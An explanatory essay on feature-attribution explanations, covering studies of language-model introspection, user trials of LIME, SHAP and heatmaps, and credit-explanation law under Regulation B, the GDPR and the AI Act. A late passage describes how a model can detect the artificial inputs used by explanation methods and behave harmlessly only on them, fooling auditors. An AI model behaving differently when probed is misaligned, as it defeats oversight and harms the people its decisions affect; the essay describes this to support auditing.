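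Accuracy alone can't show that a language model's report comes from access to its own weights. Models can sometimes identify their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes later work in which the reports followed the style of the text rather than the actual setting, so anyone reading the text could have made the same judgment.

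Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments where models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own internal states. A simple classifier given only the input, before the network had processed it, did as well as the models or better.

Random weights rule out this kind of shortcut, and Singh and colleagues call the study by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. They also note that an outsider who can watch the model choose can estimate the weights, as Plunkett and colleagues did with their regression. The model therefore has an advantage only over someone who hasn't seen its choices. A stricter standard, which Singh and colleagues attribute to Song and colleagues, requires the model's report to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same computation or less.

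Even a report that passes the test may come from memory. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to choose as Macbeth would may also have taught it to describe Macbeth's tastes, so it could report them without inspecting the process that makes its choices. In that case, further training or a change inside the network might alter the choices but not the remembered description.

Researchers can test whether a model can report on its internal state by changing that state directly while the text stays fixed. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the pattern for a concept to the internal state of Claude models, which sometimes reported that something was unusual and named the concept. Singh and colleagues repeated the test on open models and added a condition in which ordinary text told the model to be obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B performed close to chance at identifying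 whether the text or its internal state had been manipulated, so its reports may show only that something was odd.

The wider evidence is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites two experiments. In one, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In the other, models' judgements of grammar matched their own probabilities no better than other models' judgements did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

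A convincing test of self-reported weights would be to change the weight given to one factor inside the model, without retraining the model to describe itself, and check that the reported weight changes by the right amount. Comparing the report with estimates from a second model that saw the same text, and from a regression on a few of the first model's choices, would show how much of the change an outsider could have worked out.

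## Do the lists help the people who use them?

A correct list of weights is useful only if it helps somebody do something. Suppose a loan officer has the original scorecard's list of weights for our applicant. She could use it to predict how the scorecard will treat the next applicant, or to notice a mistake, such as a missed payment that belongs to somebody else with the same name. She could also use it to make better lending decisions.

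A list may help with one of these and not the others, so each needs its own test. The fairest test compares people who see the model's output and the list with people who see only the output, because any benefit may come from the output alone.

### Predicting what the model will do

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics to predict the outputs of two neural networks. One network labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to classify whether somebody earned more than $50,000. The test cases included equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, so students couldn't succeed by working out the true answer.

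In one version of the test, students studied 16 examples with the network's answers and predicted its answers for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the other version, they saw an explanation for one input and predicted the network's answer for an altered copy of that input.

Students averaged 71% accuracy on the income records before seeing explanations, and LIME raised that by 11 percentage points. On film reviews it raised accuracy by 1 point, with a margin of error of almost 10. A plausible reason is that every income record has the same few features, so what a student learns about one person's education applies to the next person, whereas the words that matter in one review may not appear in another.

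Even the result for income records is uncertain. Hase and Bansal tested five methods on two kinds of data, and LIME's gain had a p-value of 0.014. If no method worked, there would still be about a 13% chance of getting at least one p-value that low in ten independent comparisons. Students may also have improved because they studied the examples twice, although the other methods gave them the same second look and raised accuracy by about 5 points at most.

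The students also rated the explanations, and their ratings did not predict how much the explanations helped them. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a study with 43 people. Participants guessed what a picture showed from the parts an explanation had left visible, and were right 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM and 89.7% with MorphoSHAP. Yet they chose MorphoSHAP as the best explanation in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM in 15.2%. This test is weak evidence that participants understood the model, because people can recognise a dog's head without knowing how a network does it.

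None of these lists was guaranteed to be faithful. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided that problem by using a linear model, for which a list of coefficients is exact. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the model's help. Some saw its coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and both versions made the same or nearly the same predictions.

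People who saw the two coefficients guessed the model's predictions more accurately than any other group. People who saw eight coefficients did worse than those who saw none. Even when a list is exact, its length can therefore determine whether it helps or hinders people in predicting the model.

### Catching the model's mistakes

The same experiments included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. Additive models make this kind of mistake when the real price depends on an interaction between features. The cause was visible in the coefficients, but people who could see them corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't.

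Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the strange apartment. When they added a note pointing out that the apartment's combination of rooms was unusual, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. People who saw the coefficients also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where everyone estimated the price before seeing the model.

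Clinicians had a similar difficulty with heatmaps. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Each clinician saw predictions from a standard model for three patients and from a deliberately biased model for three others. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps explaining the predictions.

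| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are measured from a baseline of 73.0% without a model. With the biased model, explanations recovered 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). This result is consistent with a small harm or a moderate benefit, but even at the upper end of the interval, much of the damage would remain.

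The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted bones outside the lungs, where the X-ray showed signs of age such as low bone density. The heatmap correctly showed where the model found its information, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. A heatmap marks only locations, so a clinician has to infer from a coloured patch over the collarbone that the model used the bones to estimate the patient's age.

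This test is harder than the one Adebayo and colleagues gave their participants, who only had to rate a dog-breed classifier. A clinician who distrusts the model still has to find the right diagnosis.

There is also some evidence that explanations help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which explanations improved clinicians' combined score for accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But that score can rise even if clinicians catch no more mistakes, as long as they accept enough additional correct recommendations.

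### Making better decisions

Many studies have found that people decide better when a model gives them a recommendation and explains it than when they decide on their own. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in these earlier studies the model alone would have done better still. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the model's help, while the model alone reached 87%. When a model is more accurate than the people using it, anything that persuades them to agree with it can raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't improve their judgement.

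Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Their studies had 1,626 participants, with around 100 in each condition. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the law school admission test. LIME chose the words to highlight in the reviews, and people had written the explanations for the logic questions.

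| Who judged the beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| Model alone | 84% |
| People who saw the model's answer and its confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw highlighted words | 88% |

Bansal and colleagues tested people on beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions. On all three tasks, people working with a model did better than either did alone, but explaining the model's answers added no significant improvement. For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, explanations raised people's accuracy by about 5 points even when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the model's mistakes on book reviews were easy to see, so participants learned to rely on the model less.

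An average can hide this kind of overreliance. If the model is right with probability p, and explanations raise people's accuracy by a when it is right and lower it by b when it is wrong, the overall change is

p·a − (1 − p)·b.

The model was right on 84% of the reviews. A one-point gain in people's accuracy on those reviews would cancel a loss of more than five points on the reviews it got wrong. A trial that reports only overall accuracy could therefore find no effect even if the explanations made people considerably less accurate when the model was wrong.

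Bansal and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations also led data scientists to trust models too much when deciding whether to deploy them. That research relied on people's own ratings of their trust.

Later studies with medical images mostly find that the model's predictions, rather than the explanations, improve people's accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without a model, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. The gain from adding the heatmaps was not statistically significant.

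In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, participants estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Seeing the model's estimate cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7, and adding explanations produced no significant further improvement. The model's own error was 9.4 days, so most people would have done better to copy its answer. The effect of explanations varied widely, helping some participants and hurting others. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, so participants seemed to know whether the explanations were helping them.

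The largest of the favourable trials tested laypeople. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) asked 4,302 people to classify written radiology reports as normal or abnormal. One group had no help, another saw the model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an explanation. They report that explanations improved performance. Untrained readers may gain more from an explanation of a medical text than a neurosurgeon does from a coloured patch on a scan.

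Some of the conflict in this literature comes from different standards of success. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports a meta-analysis of 44 studies that found that people performed better overall when they had a model's advice with an explanation. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) concludes that explanations rarely enable a person and a model together to outperform both the person alone and the model alone. Both can be true, because a person can improve with a model's help and still do worse than the model would alone.

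### Professional analysts and eight kinds of Shapley value

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way a Shapley value replaces missing features matters to users. Their 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews of cases from one private fraud dataset and four public datasets on credit, home-equity loans, income and maternal health.

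In each review, participants saw the case and the model's score and decided whether the case was risky. Most reviews also included a bar chart of Shapley weights and a short statement of reasons based on them. The layout never changed, and participants did not know which version they were seeing. They also rated how confident they were in the decision and how clear the explanation was.

The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Accuracy and confidence are relative to reviews without an explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation.

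| What replaces a missing feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The average value | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Any value in the feature's range, with equal probability | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values from a random real case | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Values drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values that tend to accompany the known ones | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
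| Values from an altered case with a chosen output | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from real cases with a chosen range of outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version reliably changed accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. For an analyst who would be right 80% of the time without an explanation, the 95% interval for accuracy with the most successful version runs from about 76% to 87%. The study is good evidence against a large benefit but doesn't rule out a smaller one that would still be useful.

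Confidence rose most with the conditional version (1.58 in the table), which can give weight to features the model doesn't use. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer uncritically. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a reason to worry about automation bias but doesn't prove it, since people can feel surer of a decision without following the model more often.

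Across all cases, no standard quality metric predicted greater clarity or confidence. Replacing missing features with zeros gave the best result on a test that deletes the top features, yet participants rated those explanations the least clear. They also found the version in the table's last row confusing, although it did best at concentrating the weights on a few features, which researchers often assume makes a list easier to read. Overall, more concentrated weights were associated with lower confidence.

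This result means that a developer can't use the metrics to choose the list that analysts will understand best, though a developer may still need them to check whether a list fits the model. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested only logistic regression and boosted trees on tables of data, and they note that images and language may give different results.

Other recent work also finds that explanations change how people feel more easily than how well they decide. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a 2026 review, covers 20 studies of explainability. Explanations increased trust and reliance in several of these studies, but in others they demanded more mental effort, slowed people down or failed to increase trust.

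### Is the list, the format or the task to blame?

An explanation may fail to help people because it misdescribes the model, because they can't use it in that form, or because it adds nothing useful for the task. Most trials compare one method's explanations with no explanation, so they can't show which of these causes is responsible.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, isolated the effect of faithfulness by inventing both the data and the classifier. They showed 200 people line graphs with a highlighted region and asked them to predict which of two classes an AI would choose. The highlighting overlapped the part that determined the class by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it.

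People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% faithfulness than at 100%, so unfaithful explanations cause harm. But their accuracy was no lower at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Small improvements on a faithfulness benchmark may therefore make no difference to users.

Even when the explanations were fully correct, only some of the people who saw them predicted well above chance. Some participants predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. People's ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only when the explanations were fully correct, which suggests that users of a faulty list will have trouble noticing that they have misunderstood.

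Researchers can also test whether a list's content matters by scrambling it. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers kept the model's recommended insulin dose but shuffled the contributions among the features, without telling the doctors. If doctors respond to the shuffled list as they do to the real one, having a list matters more to them than what it contains.

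A faithful list may also lack the information a task requires. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) proposes training a program to do the user's task from the explanations before recruiting any people. If the program fails, people probably will too. If it succeeds and people fail, the explanations contain the information, and the problem is the presentation or the readers. For a scorecard with a condition on income, this check could quickly show whether a few lists are enough to reveal the condition.

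Researchers can test the format by presenting the same content in different ways. For example, the warning about the odd apartment improved people's judgement without changing the model or its coefficients. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* compared highlighted text, tables, flowcharts and decision trees in a small experiment on medical diagnosis. The format affected mental effort and trust, with decision trees needing the least effort, but it did not significantly affect accuracy.

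The review of medical imaging also describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts saw counterfactual pictures, LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. The counterfactuals did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But they differ from the other two methods in both information and format, so the result doesn't show which difference made them better.

Better lists won't always help people make better decisions. Bansal and colleagues had a team member choose convincing phrases from each review, as an upper limit on the quality of highlights. These phrases raised people's opinion of the AI's help but did not significantly improve their accuracy. This suggests that more sensible-looking highlights would not have improved accuracy either. It doesn't show whether perfectly faithful highlights would, because the phrases supported an answer without describing how the model reached it.

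A list explains the model's answer, but a decision-maker needs to know whether that answer is right. People can judge this for themselves in a task like reading a short review, so highlights save them little effort. When they can't judge it, as with an unfamiliar ultrasound image, even a faithful list may not help. Lists seem most likely to help between these extremes, where a weight directs people to something they can check. For example, the loan officer can discover that a missed payment belongs to somebody else if the list prompts her to look at the payment record and the record is detailed enough to show it.

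Researchers can find such tasks by revealing the case, the prediction and the explanation one at a time and recording the person's decision at each stage. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses this kind of design to separate the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction, and concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support. People may also need practice with feedback to learn when to rely on a list. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025), a meta-analysis of people working with AI, found only ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance during the main task.

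## Do the lists satisfy laws that require reasons for a decision?

Lenders may have to list their reasons whether or not the list helps anyone decide better. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant the specific reasons or that she has a right to them. Under the regulation's wording, quoted in the BankersOnline forum thread *Reg B adverse action*, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

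The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes the official commentary on this rule as *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. But if the age of her car was a principal factor, the lender must name it, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

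### Reasons from a scorecard

The commentary describes two ways to pick the reasons. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average, and names the factors on which she falls furthest below the average. The lender can average over everybody who applied, or only over those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar to those of either method.

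On our original scorecard, the applicant scored 42 and needed 60. Suppose the average applicant who barely passes earns $52,000, has missed two payments and has four years of credit history.

| Factor | Her points | Average of all applicants | Difference | Average of those who barely pass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 50 | −10 | 52 | −12 |
| Missed payments | −30 | −10 | −20 | −20 | −10 |
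| Credit history | 12 | 20 | −8 | 8 | +4 |

If the score is a sum of terms fᵢ(xᵢ), one for each factor, the differences are

fᵢ(xᵢ) − average of fᵢ over the comparison group.

For an additive scorecard, the procedure in the commentary calculates each factor's SHAP weight, if we replace missing features independently and use the comparison group as the baseline.

The main reason still depends on the comparison group. It is missed payments in the first comparison and income in the second, and the CFPB accepts both. The second comparison seems more useful to an applicant who wants to know why she fell short of the pass mark, because its differences add up to the 18 points she was missing.

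### When a factor has no points of its own

Both methods assume that each factor has its own points. Under the rule that missed payments count only when income is below $45,000, our applicant loses 30 points because she has missed three payments and earns $40,000. A lender could record this loss under missed payments. Compared with the average applicant, she would then be 30 points lower on missed payments and 10 lower on income. Or the lender could record the loss as a penalty for low income, which would put her 40 points lower on income and level on missed payments. Both records describe the same rule, but they lead to different main reasons, and the second leaves out missed payments.

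The Shapley value splits the joint effect, which gives −30 for income and −10 for missed payments. This convention is reasonable, but we can't check whether its results are "substantially similar" to those of the two standard methods, because those methods give no definite answer here.

Comparing the applicant with people who barely passed removes the ambiguity but hides the income condition. Under this rule, anyone who earns $45,000 or more scores at least 65, so everyone who passes with 60 to 64 points earns less. Suppose these people average $41,000 in income, one missed payment and five years of history, for a score of 61. Missed payments count for all of them, so the score is a plain sum within this group. Compared with their average, our applicant's score differs by −1 for income, −20 for missed payments and +2 for history. A notice based on these figures would give missed payments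 as the main reason and leave out that earning $5,000 more would have got her the loan.

In this small example, the lender could name both factors. The notice would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the factors work together. Choosing which factors to name is harder when a model has hundreds of variables, because many may contribute to a refusal and the notice has room for only about four. Krishna and colleagues found that methods often disagree about the top features. When they do, the reasons an applicant gets for the same refusal will depend on which method the lender uses.

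Some versions of SHAP also fit the rule better than others. The commentary bars a lender from disclosing factors that its system did not score. The conditional version can give weight to factors that the model never uses, so the version that replaces factors independently seems safer for these notices.

A lender's model may use a credit score from another company as an input. US law requires the lender to disclose the key factors behind that score, but the CFPB states that this disclosure doesn't satisfy the separate requirement to give reasons for refusing credit. The lender therefore can't use the list of factors that came with the score as an explanation of its own model's decision.

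### The withdrawn guidance

The CFPB issued two circulars on these notices. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the CFPB's sample forms. The CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*.

The withdrawal covered 67 documents. The National Consumer Law Center's summary, *Federal Agency Interpretation*, explains that the CFPB no longer wanted to issue this kind of guidance in general, and that the agency did not question any document's content in its notice. In *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), the law firm Venable expects federal and state enforcement, supervision and private lawsuits to keep shaping what lenders do.

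The commentary on Regulation B isn't among the withdrawn documents, so lenders that use complex models still have to give specific and accurate reasons, but they have less official advice on how to find them. The commentary doesn't prescribe one method, and the notice only has to name the factors, so an applicant usually can't tell how her lender chose them.

### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

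European law requires more than the names of factors. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a fully automated decision with significant effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court found that this didn't enable her to understand how the agency had arrived at her score. The agency's information also indicated that her credit standing was very good, which didn't fit the refusal.

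A list that gives every factor equal weight is still a list of weights, though a very poor one. Our three lenders who look for a guarantor and collateral all weight the two factors equally, although their rules differ.

An expert appointed by another Austrian court thought the woman should get her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. For a scorecard, this is a short document that an applicant could use to recalculate her score. A neural network's formula has millions of parameters, and there may be no separate value for each factor.

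The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the person has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the system used, and its main purpose is to let her give her point of view and contest the decision. A company is not excused from this duty because its system is complicated. The Court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient, for a credit profile like this one, to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

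A list of weights can identify the data that mattered, and if the model is a sum, the list also conveys the procedure. But on the scorecard with the condition, the income threshold is surely one of the principles the lender applied, and the list omits it. The list can also be wrong about how different data would have changed the result, as it is for our applicant with two fewer missed payments.

A counterfactual explanation is closer to what the Court suggested and can be easier to contest. If the agency had told the woman that she would have got the contract if she had lived at a different address, she could have objected that her address doesn't show whether she can pay €10 a month.

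### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case, SCHUFA, the same court interpreted this broadly. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract.

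The EU's AI Act adds a right that can apply when a person makes the final decision. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, covers the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, except for one category. These systems include ones for recruitment and credit scoring, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by another law firm, Paul, Weiss. If a decision significantly affects people and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

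The right in Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so the GDPR takes precedence. An article from the research group AlgoSoc argues that this may limit Article 86's practical effect. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively.

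A list of weights can supply only part of the reasons for a decision. It may identify the main elements of a model's score, but it can't show what role the score played in the decision. The list would look the same whether a loan officer overruled the model or approved its answer without reading the file.

It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, gave the date as 2 August 2026, the general date for the AI Act. Amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 then postponed many obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. However, the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that obligations the amendments don't specifically address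 keep their dates.

Article 86, read literally, has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so a bank could argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk before December 2027. The literal reading seems to fit the text better, but people may not be able to rely on the right until a court settles the question or December 2027 arrives.

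### Is attribution good enough for compliance?

Günther, Sebastian Bordt, Ulrike von Luxburg and colleagues find it hard to imagine that local post-hoc methods in their current form could be appropriate under the AI Act. Because of their theorem about complex models, they think such explanations would need further information, such as a guarantee of stability. They also cite a 2022 paper by Bordt and others, which found that post-hoc explanations don't serve their purpose in many legal contexts.

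The lists do have practical advantages. A bank may have to explain thousands of refusals, and software can compute a list for each. LIME and KernelSHAP need only a model's outputs, so a bank can use them on a model it bought and can't inspect. The bank also doesn't have to replace an accurate model with a simpler one, an advantage that Günther and colleagues acknowledge.

The theorem is a weaker objection to these lists under US law than under European law. A US notice has to name a few factors correctly but doesn't have to help the applicant predict anything. Attribution seems defensible for these notices if the lender checks that the top factors stay the same across reasonable methods and comparison groups. In Europe, the explanation should help a person contest the decision, and for that she often needs to know what the model would have decided for somebody slightly different from her.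 The lender can find this out by running the model again, or it can use a model with few joint effects and disclose those effects.

### When the lender explains its own model

The company that has to explain a refusal has often built the model too, and it may prefer explanations that protect a trade secret, avoid a complaint or hide discrimination. Even an honest lender has a lot of freedom in choosing an explanation. In our examples, it could make either income or missed payments the main reason by choosing a comparison group or how to divide the joint effect.

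A dishonest lender can go further and make a discriminatory model produce innocuous lists, as Slack and colleagues showed for LIME and SHAP in 2020. This might work because both methods rely largely on artificial inputs, which often look unlike any real applicant. A program that recognised these inputs could apply a harmless rule to them and a discriminatory one to real people, and the weights would then mostly describe the harmless rule. Günther and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Sharma and others on developing a model and its explanations together so that the explanations always look harmless.

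The Austrian court in the Dun & Bradstreet case worried that a right to an explanation would be worthless if companies could give false ones. Its expert suggested that the woman also receive a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union didn't give her a general right to such a list, but held that a company wanting to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must hand them to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see. Austria's rule that trade secrets normally override the right of access was therefore incompatible with EU law.

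Günther and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Robi Bhattacharjee and Ulrike von Luxburg which showed that explanations are hard to audit in hindsight. For example, suppose an expert auditor has only a lender's past decisions and the reasons it gave. To test whether missed payments caused a refusal, she would look for an applicant with fewer missed payments who was otherwise identical. The scorecard of Bücker and colleagues has 16 variables. If each had five bands, there would be about 150 billion possible kinds of applicant, so she might never find a match.

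An auditor who can run the model can change one factor and see whether the decision changes, so she doesn't have to search for pairs. She would have to check that the lender really uses this model, and that her test cases are realistic enough that a program designed to deceive auditors couldn't detect them. In the EU, the GDPR gives supervisory authorities the power to obtain all the information they need for their tasks.

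The extra guarantees that Günther and colleagues propose would also make explanations easier to check. If a bank promises that extra income is worth a fixed number of points within a certain range, an auditor can disprove it by finding one person in that range whose score changes differently. A notice that lists only "missed payments" and "income" contains no such prediction to test.
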